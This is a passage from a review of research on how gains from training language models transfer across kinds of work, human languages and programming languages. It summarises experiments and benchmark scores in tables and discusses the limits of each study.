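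Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism. A model can approach a problem with several strategies and chooses each with some probability. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that earn rewards more common and the others rarer, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the idealised version of the theory, training keeps a set S of strategies and eliminates the rest. If only the strategies in a set M work on a new task, the probability of choosing one that works becomes

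P(S ∩ M) / P(S),

where both probabilities are those of the original model. Suppose that model chooses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and working backwards 20%, and mathematics training keeps the first two. On a new task that only search can solve, the probability of choosing it rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. On a task that requires working backwards, the probability of success falls from 20% to zero.

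Across 16 answers to each question, the average number of distinct strategies the Qwen model used fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. Training either taught the model new strategies or made very rare ones more common.

### Agents can lose skills

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training an agent on one task often made it worse at others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were an online shop, a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Success fell in 16 of 18 comparisons involving an environment not used in the reinforcement learning.

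Training on household tasks raised success on those tasks by 47 points but cut success on shop tasks from 34.4% to 15.2%. This drop is less striking than it seems, because the researchers had just given the starting model a short course of shop training, and the drop may mainly come from forgetting it.

The losses also depended on the training environment, and were smaller after training on Sokoban than after training in the more realistic household. Liu and colleagues suspected that environments with more to read and longer plans preserve skills better, so they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw during training. Overall performance in the other environments improved in all six comparisons. Their only evidence about longer plans was a correlation across four environments. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that transfer among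 six reasoning fields varies sharply with the field a model trains on.

### From office work to software

The best evidence of transfer between distant kinds of work comes from Mehta's experiment. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so they had a commercial interest in finding that their tasks teach general skills. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web searches and file systems. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 steps. None of the tasks were software engineering tasks.

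The original model failed so often that reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reward, so the team first used supervised training on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. The team then applied reinforcement learning, basing the reward mainly on the share of a task's requirements that the model met. The scores below are pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt.

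| Test | Before | After | Gain | Ratio in points | Ratio on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | – | – |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with users, for example about flights) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
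| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in real software projects) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The ratios, which divide each gain by the gain on held-out office tasks, are less precise than they look. The held-out set has only 40 tasks, and the model went from solving 4 of them to solving 11. If the true gain on office work were 10 points, the ratio for SWE-Bench Pro would be 0.58.

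The gains on the external tests are uncertain too. Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation based on the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro puts the gain on that test between about 1.5 and 10 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, which has about 90 tasks, the gain amounts to two or three tasks and could easily be chance. Toolathlon is less independent than the other tests, because the training collection was inspired by it and reuses some of its tool servers and formats.

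The model's behaviour changed along with its scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, it used a standard testing program in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. It reread less of what it had already seen, and its patches added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns in 103 tasks that only the trained model solved. In one office task, the original model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue and checked only its own extract. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors. In a software task, the original model removed some functions without looking for code that still called them. The trained model found and updated that code. In both tasks, the trained model checked what mattered for the task, which doesn't require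 office knowledge to help with software. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, so the examples don't show how common the pattern was.

Another possible explanation is that the model partly learned to keep trying. For attempts that met fewer than half of the requirements, the reward had a floor that rose with the number of tool calls and with finishing normally. Some of the model's habits may also have come from Kimi K2.6, whose own training is outside the experiment. If Kimi picked up the habit of checking its work from writing software, the office attempts could have passed that habit on. The team did not test the supervised and reinforcement stages separately.

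Mehta's team ran the full experiment once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't compare office training with an equal amount of software training, which would have shown how much of the available gain office training achieved. A second and third pass through the same 363 tasks eventually made the model worse, which suggests that variety matters more than repetition.

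### A larger model

The largest model in this line of work is Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it on 1,700 coding tasks with reinforcement learning alone. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six external benchmarks, though several individual results are inconclusive. On SWE-Bench Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to 9.7 points. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems and can take hours, the model solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. The pooled gain over five independent sets of tasks was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0.

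Coding tasks resemble each other much more than office work resembles coding, and the training tasks deliberately followed two common benchmark formats. However, four of the benchmarks came out after the team had collected its training data, and two ran in a harness that the model had never been trained with. The model gained more than 14 points on each of those two. In *CoTrace* (2026), by contrast, gains of 10 and 12 tasks on one benchmark shrank to about one task or none when the researchers changed both the benchmark and the harness.

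All-or-nothing scoring can make a modest improvement look large. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the original Kimi model's median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, but a task counts as solved only if everything works. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 95% of the time will complete 36% of such tasks, and one that meets each 98% of the time will complete 67%. Slightly more careful work can therefore raise scores a lot on any benchmark scored this way, including those on unfamiliar subjects, without the model learning anything about the subject. The researchers likewise conclude that "a way of finishing work" carried over, not knowledge of the field.

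*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports higher transfer ratios for a different skill, predicting how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Training on terminal commands alone raised a model's score on predicting terminal responses by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for tools connected through a common standard, which gives ratios of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.35. These gains in other environments appeared within the first ten training steps. This may mean that the model could already predict much of how computers respond and quickly learned to put its predictions in the required form.

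### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most of these experiments used tasks with answers that a program can check. Conversation has no such answers, so developers usually train models for it with a reward model, which has learned from people's preferences and scores the whole response. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on either kind of task improves the other. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied the kind of prompt and the kind of reward separately.

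| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
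| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did (93% of the gain), but training on mathematics produced only 45% of the gain in conversation that training on conversation did. Changing the reward on mathematics prompts made little difference, presumably because replies to competition problems can't differ much in quality once the answer is right. With more open questions, the reward model helped a great deal. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may reward correctness and sound reasoning as well as good conversation, whereas an answer checker checks only the final answer.

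The mathematics prompts included almost no programming problems, yet training on them with an answer checker raised the programming score by about 24 points. Training probably made the model better at using what it had learned from code during pretraining, since competition mathematics could hardly teach it that much programming. An analysis of its mathematics errors suggests that the improvement came from more than better formatting. Only 1.8% of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

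The conversation scores are somewhat uncertain because another AI model judged the responses, and it may favour the same kinds of response as the reward model. The experiment also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it may overstate how much a fully trained commercial model would gain.

### Reusable skills and the limits set by data

Some researchers try to design training that transfers. *Hybrid-Gym*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, breaks down the work of coding agents into skills that many tasks share. It then trains models on synthetic exercises in these skills, such as finding the right function in a large body of code or tracing which parts depend on each other. This training raised a model's score by 25.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It also added 7.9 points on SWT-Bench Verified, which covers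 writing tests, and 5.1 on Commit-0 Lite, which covers building software libraries.

Whether this counts as transfer depends on how tasks are divided. The model had practised some parts of fixing an issue, but never the whole task. Developers may not need to anticipate every task if they can train models on the parts that many tasks share. The uneven gains suggest that finding a function is a larger part of fixing an issue than of building a library.

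The limits of such reuse are easier to see in an artificial setting. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the shortest path between two points on a map. They controlled all the data the models were given, so they could change the map and the length of the path separately. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a similar experiment, compares changing the map to learning to find routes in New York and then using a map of Paris.

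The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on paths longer than those in training. Tong and colleagues attribute these failures to recursive instability, which roughly means that a procedure that works for a few steps breaks down when the model has to keep applying it to its own earlier results. The coverage of the training data limited what the models could do. Reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending that limit, and more computation at test time improved scores but did not enable the models to solve the longer paths.

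This result is cleaner than any from a commercial model, but it may not apply to agents with tools. Tong's models had to find the whole path on their own, while a coding agent can run its program after each change and correct mistakes before they accumulate. That may be why Kimi K2.7 Code improved on builds far longer than its training tasks, though the evidence for that improvement comes from only four additional tasks.

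### Consequences for the three views

Training on one kind of task does not always improve others. Liu's agents mostly got worse outside the environment they were trained in, and training on the same mathematics problems helped one model and hurt another on many tasks. The evidence better fits a narrower view, that gains carry over through careful habits, such as rereading the requirements and testing the result, which are useful in most kinds of work. Mehta's office experiment is the strongest evidence for this view, but it was a single training run by a company with a stake in the result.

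People who think gains follow the training data can accept much of this. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that office training helped the model use knowledge from pretraining more reliably, and the web is full of code. If so, the model's knowledge comes from the data it was trained on, and the habits for using that knowledge transfer between tasks. The two views would then differ most over fields that pretraining barely covers, such as a programming language with little public code, because the model would have less knowledge to apply there. None of the large-model experiments tested such a field.

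The third view, that models mainly get better at learning during a task, fits how Mehta's trained model used its extra skill. It ran tests, which helps only where there is something to test. Its results on BFCL-V4 also fit this view. It gained about 5 points on multi-turn or agent-like tasks and less than 3 on one set of simpler function calls, and it lost slightly on another set of simpler calls. But the simpler calls started with higher scores, which left less room to improve, and the differences are small enough that a second training run might not reproduce them.

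## Transfer across human languages

Most correct answers stay correct when a task is translated. Researchers can therefore give a model the same task in two languages, which they can rarely do when the kind of work changes. They can also check whether a newer model that does better in English has improved as much in Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba.

A model can fail in another language for several reasons. To answer a question in Bengali about how old a German composer was when a certain opera house opened, it has to understand the question, recall two dates that may have appeared only in its German training data, and subtract one from the other. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) separates the transfer of skills, such as summarising, from the transfer of knowledge, where a model learns a fact in one language and is asked for it in another. Skills transfer between languages much more fully than facts do.

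### Shared representations

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal computations, suggests that models share some of what they learn between languages, so training in English could improve performance in Bengali. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages and traced which features became active. Features are internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same features for smallness and oppositeness appeared each time and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. However, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

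The shared concepts might simply be English ones, since English dominates most training data. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 90% and 20% of the text, and one further model had no English at all. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share p of its activations that fell in each language, and then the entropy

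H = −Σ p log p,

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds to a single language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 1. In the 12-layer models, this score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same in the model without English, so a shared space doesn't depend on one dominant language.

The early and late layers, which turn words into concepts and concepts back into words, are more language-specific, so a model can have a concept and still fail to recognise or produce the word for it in a given language. Harrasse and colleagues made a model switch its output language by changing a few features in the final layers. They also found that the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers then had to reassemble.

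### Gains from one model to the next

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares two generations of models on easy school science questions in English and five African languages. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's reported scores.

| Language | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7 | 94.8 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Swahili | 83.5 | 86.5 | 3.0 | 18% |
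| Amharic | 27.4 | 71.4 | 44.0 | 61% |
| Hausa | 28.8 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 65% |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 57% |
| Yoruba | 31.7 | 65.8 | 34.1 | 50% |

Most of the questions offer four answers, so GPT-4 scored close to chance in the last four languages. The gain in Amharic was more than eight times the gain in English, probably because GPT-4o had become much better at reading Amharic rather than because progress in English carried over. In Swahili, which GPT-4 already handled well, the gain was smaller than in English and, with only 520 questions, could be due to chance.

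More recent figures come from Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*, which gives each Claude model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. The scores are from a test based on MMLU, a large English multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 come from an earlier version of the page, and those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are calculated from absolute scores that Anthropic published before that.

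| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Hindi | 89.3 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Bengali | 85.9 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 83.9 | 87.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| Yoruba | 64.9 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 93.6 |

The fairest comparison is between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not reason at length before answering, whereas the later models did, and the scores for Sonnet 5.5 come from Global-MMLU, a different multilingual version of MMLU.

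The page doesn't give the English scores of Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but its relative scores are enough to compare gains. A language that scores a fraction r of the English score F trails English by (1 − r)F points. For Yoruba, this gap went from 0.236 times the old English score to 0.203 times the new one, so it narrowed unless the English score rose by at least 16%. A rise that large is impossible from about 90%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached. Sonnet 4.5 therefore gained more points in Yoruba than in English, and the same calculation shows this for all 14 languages. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because English had less room to improve.

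The best current models have almost closed the gap on this kind of test. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba and 99.2% in both Swahili and Bengali. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba. Not every new model brings a clear gain. *GPT-5*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual, reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was slightly better than its predecessor, o3, in eight languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in five others.

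In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reached similar conclusions with harder questions. They tested 20 models on MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has 588 multiple-choice questions in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and an average of 8.7 points higher in the other languages, a transfer ratio of 0.95. Among Google's open models, Gemma 4 31B scored 18.4 points higher than Gemma 3 27B in English and an average of 20.0 points higher in the other languages. These averages combine German and French with Wolof and Zulu, so an individual language could have gained little.

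Bajpai and colleagues also wanted a measure that doesn't rise just because a model gets better at English. They had each model answer every question ten times in each language. For each question i, they recorded the success rate s in English and the average success rate t in the other languages, then fitted a line through the origin with slope

m = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ².

A slope of 0.9 means a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time in English should do so about 72% of the time in another language. The median slope on MMLU-ProX-Lite was 0.73 for models with training data from before January 2025 and 0.88 for later ones. On a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, it rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

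### Training reasoning in one language

Commercial models' scores can't show whether English training caused their gains in other languages. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine small open models on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzles, in one language at a time. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for reasoning in English, whatever the puzzle's language. They then tested the models in 14 languages, both on the kinds of puzzle used in training and on 30 new kinds. The table gives average gains in percentage points for six of the languages.

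| Test language | Practised kinds, trained in English | Practised kinds, trained in the test language | New kinds, trained in English | New kinds, trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

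On the kinds of puzzle the models had trained on, gains from English training carried over to Bengali and German at a ratio of 0.88 and to Swahili at 0.67. The models mostly reasoned in English even when questions were in other languages, so the smaller gain in Swahili probably comes from misunderstanding the questions. Training in Swahili nearly doubled the Swahili gain on these puzzles. But on new kinds of puzzle it added only 1.5 points to the gain from English training, so much of its advantage may have come from the models getting used to the wording of particular puzzles.

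English was often not the best language to train in. For example, training in Spanish improved performance in French more than training in English did. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning in other languages transferred better than reinforcement learning in English, and that both transferred better than supervised training.

Leaving English out of training can hurt performance, though. In Dobler's experiment, three Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason were trained on puzzles in other languages and lost 12 to 21 points on hard mathematics, averaged over those languages. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided the loss. Dobler's team ran each experiment only once, so the size of any single loss is uncertain. *IRIS* (2026) reports that adding English problems turned stagnant or declining training in Hindi and Marathi into steady improvement.

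### Facts learned in another language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recall a fact in one language when it is written about mainly in another. For example, few texts outside German mention that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt. The 384 questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and each question was translated into the other 11. GPT-4o transferred best, repeating 67% of its correct answers when asked in another language.

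The models usually understood the translated questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 62% of the translated questions that it had answered correctly in the source language, and 96% when it was also given the original article in that language. Naming the source language in the prompt, without the article, raised the figure from 62% to 70%, so the model had stored some facts that it could not retrieve when the question was in another language.

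Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. When Bajpai and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash reason at its default length rather than the minimum, its accuracy on these questions rose by 2.8 points in the source language and 8.2 points in the other languages. The model wrote about 96% of its reasoning in English, although the researchers didn't see it translate whole questions first.

Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on these questions as stalled, but their figures show some improvement. The median slope rose from 0.65 for older models to 0.75 for newer ones, still well below the slopes for reasoning. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose by 17.6 points in the source language and 16.0 in the other languages. However, a fact with no Wikipedia article in a language may still appear in other text in that language, so some of this gain may come from training data coverage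 rather than transfer.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling the training text. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They trained other copies on the same Persian text after removing every sentence that mentioned the people, places and things in a set of 500 facts. They then asked all the models to pick the true statement from five in Persian. The false statements gave plausible wrong answers, such as another large city in the same country.

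| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both parts of a fact | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming its subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

By this rough measure, about three tenths of the improvement from Persian training remained when the model could get the facts only from English. The result depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Of the facts the English model knew, the model trained on Persian text without the relevant sentences got about half right when the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, it did little better than a model that had never seen Persian.

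The model had 572 million parameters, so a large commercial model may share more facts between languages. Persian also has a different script from English, which seems to matter. On Goldman's questions, Bajpai and colleagues found an average slope of 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones. Script made almost no difference on mathematics, and on MMLU-ProX-Lite the slope was slightly higher for different scripts. A name such as Tobias Meister looks the same in German and Indonesian but not in Japanese, which may be why a change of script hinders the transfer of facts more than that of reasoning.

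### What translated tests miss

Translation errors can make a model look worse in a language than it is. If a translator changes a number, a model that correctly solves the translated problem is marked wrong. Such errors matter most for the best models, because they make few mistakes of their own. MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, contained enough errors that other researchers published a corrected version. Bajpai and colleagues used that version, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 99.3% on it outside English.

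A translated test also keeps the subject matter of the original. MMLU includes sections on US history and foreign policy. A model that answers them correctly in Swahili has shown that it can process Swahili and recall facts about the United States, but a Kenyan user may need to know about Kenyan land law.

Contamination can carry over from English too. If a model has memorised an English question and its answer, it may only have to recognise the question in Bengali. Its scores in the two languages will then be close even if it could not solve a new problem in either. Filters that match shared wording won't detect a translation. Bajpai and colleagues accept that contamination could explain part of the near-perfect transfer they found in newer models.

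Tests written in each language avoid awkward translations and can cover local subjects. For example, a native speaker wrote the Persian sentences for Oji's test. But if each language has its own questions, scores in Bengali may be lower just because the Bengali questions were harder. Goldman's method is a useful compromise because it takes questions from local articles and then uses the same questions in every language. It still relies on translation, though people checked every question and answer.

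Multiple-choice and short factual questions require little writing from a model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests writing by having models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, without extended reasoning, scored 93.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of text and 79.4 on those with little. The open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. In Bajpai's study, GPT-OSS-120B had a slope of 0.97 on mathematics problems in languages that included Swahili and Telugu. The two tests use different languages, but evidently a model can solve problems in a language without being able to write it well.

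### How far the amount of text explains the difference

Gains in reasoning and answering multiple-choice questions now carry over to most languages that developers test, including Bengali and Swahili. Models still lag at recalling local facts and at writing in languages with little available text. The amount of text in a language explains part of this gap. In Anthropic's tables, every model scores lowest in Yoruba, and smaller models do especially badly in it.

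But among languages that have a lot of text, the amount explains much less of the difference in transfer. In Dobler's experiment, training in English raised scores on practised puzzles more in Bengali than in Chinese, although the web has far more Chinese. In Goldman's study, only 23.5% of the facts Gemini 2.0 Pro could state in Portuguese transferred to Japanese, but all of those it could state in German transferred to Indonesian, although the web has much more Japanese.

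Transfer also depends on how much text about a subject exists in the source language. The Persian historical figures and other Persian subjects in Oji's test appeared about as often in the Persian text as the internationally known subjects did. In the English text, the typical Persian subject appeared 284 times and the typical international one 196,000 times. When mentions of the subjects were removed from the Persian text, the model transferred 41.5% of the international facts it knew in English. It transferred 25.0% of the Persian facts it knew in English, no better than a model without Persian training.

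It is harder to tell how much of a commercial model's gains in a language like Yoruba comes from progress in English. Dobler's results show that training in English can raise scores in a language with little text. But a developer may also have added Yoruba text between one model and the next, and gains from that text would come from better coverage of Yoruba rather than transfer from English.

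## Transfer across programming languages

Python dominates coding benchmarks much as English dominates general ones. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, consists entirely of issues from Python projects, so developers could raise their models' scores on it by improving only their Python skills. Transfer is in one respect easier to measure between programming languages than between human languages, because researchers can run a program in Rust or Java and see whether it passes the tests, without relying on a translator or an AI judge.

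### Repairing real software

In 2025, two groups built benchmarks to test whether success at repairing Python projects carries over to other common languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 issues from GitHub projects in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The published version adds Python, for a total of 2,132 issues. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested three coding agents, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,110 tasks in four languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

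| Agent | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 24.1 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| SWE-agent | 24.1 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Agentless | 20.1 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

The tasks differ between languages, so the lower scores could reflect harder tasks. But the size of the changes doesn't fully explain the scores. All three agents did better in Java than in TypeScript, even though the original developers' solutions changed an average of 9.8 functions and classes in Java and 2.1 in TypeScript. Rashid and colleagues think the scores probably also reflect how much of each language the pretraining data contained.

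The agents' own software was also better suited to Python. Agentless had relied on a tool that parses only Python, so the researchers had to replace it. Even with the replacement, Agentless found 61% of the files that needed changing in Python projects but only 17.5% in TypeScript projects.

Scores on a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, were close to 100% by late 2026. It has 300 tasks in nine languages. SWE-bench reported in its announcement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of them, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *SWE-bench Multilingual*, lists 89.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

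From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, the multilingual score rose by 53.6 points. The Python score started at 63%, so it could rise by at most 37 points. On the probit scale, which allows for such ceilings, the Python score would have had to reach 99% to match the multilingual gain. So the models have probably improved at least as much outside Python as in it, although the two multilingual scores come from different harnesses.

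This doesn't show that getting better at Python caused the improvement. Developers may have trained newer models on repairs in the other languages, and the tasks come from public GitHub projects that may be in the training data. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions word for word.

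### The same problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) compares languages by setting the same programming-contest problems in 12 of them. Each solution reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so one set of tests works for every language. The researchers tested 24 open models on problems published between February and May 2025, to limit contamination, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved.

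| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Scala | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 27.5 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.0 |

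The Qwen3 model led in Python but trailed GPT-OSS-120B by almost 23 points in Rust. The Nemotron model nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1 in Python but scored only 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model the same size as Nemotron, was much weaker in Python but scored about nine times as high in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute Nemotron's poor results to a lack of explicit training in several programming languages. They also warn that models can fail these tests by getting the input or output format wrong, so Nemotron's low score doesn't necessarily mean that it knows almost no Rust.

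A model's lead in Python is therefore a poor guide to its lead in other languages. In the same scores, gains carry over better than leads do. The table shows the points gained in four comparisons, each between two versions or settings of the same model.

| Change | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Ruby | Scala | Average of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, from low to medium reasoning effort | 15.1 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
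| GPT-OSS-20B, from low to medium reasoning effort | 17.4 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, from the first version to Thinking-2507 | 15.1 | 17.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 24.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, from the first version to Thinking-2507 | 9.0 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 13.3 | −4.7 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

The average transfer ratios are 0.97 and 0.94 for the two GPT-OSS models, and 0.99 and 0.84 for the two Qwen3 models. Longer reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models by a similar amount in every language, presumably because planning a solution is much the same in any language. The new versions of Qwen3 improved much less evenly. The larger model gained 2.8 points in Ruby and 24.0 in Scala, and the smaller one lost 4.7 points in Ruby. Further training can change both what a model knows about each language and how reliably it follows the required format, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

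These results cover open models from 2025, languages with plenty of public code, and short programs, where most of the difficulty is in finding the algorithm. Python's advantage may not hold for other kinds of work.

### Whole files and whole projects

In tests based on larger projects, Python can be the hardest language. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could rebuild code from 58 open-source projects in five languages, from single functions to entire projects. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the rebuilt code passed every test. RepoCoder is a method that looks up related code in the project before the model writes a function.

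| Task and system | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder | 42.1 | 65.4 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 78.5 |
| One file, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 61.5 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 82.9 | 66.0 |
| Whole project from a description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 7.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 16.7 | 18.2 |

Each language has its own set of projects, and the Python ones may be harder to rebuild, so these results don't show that the models are worse at Python. The samples of whole projects are also tiny, and 7.7% is one Python project out of 13. The same caution applies to the Python lead in SWE-PolyBench, where the tasks also differed by language. Among these studies, only Ivanova's kept the tasks the same across languages.

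Yang's team also measured how much a model benefits from being able to read the rest of a project while it works. GPT-5.4 rebuilt files first from a written prompt alone, then in Codex, an agent that can read the rest of the project and edit files. With Codex, the share of files that passed every test rose in all five languages, by 15 percentage points in JavaScript and 34.5 in Java. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing overall from the same kind of access, and its Python score halved. Twenty of its 150 attempts produced nothing to test, some because they ran past a ten-minute limit.

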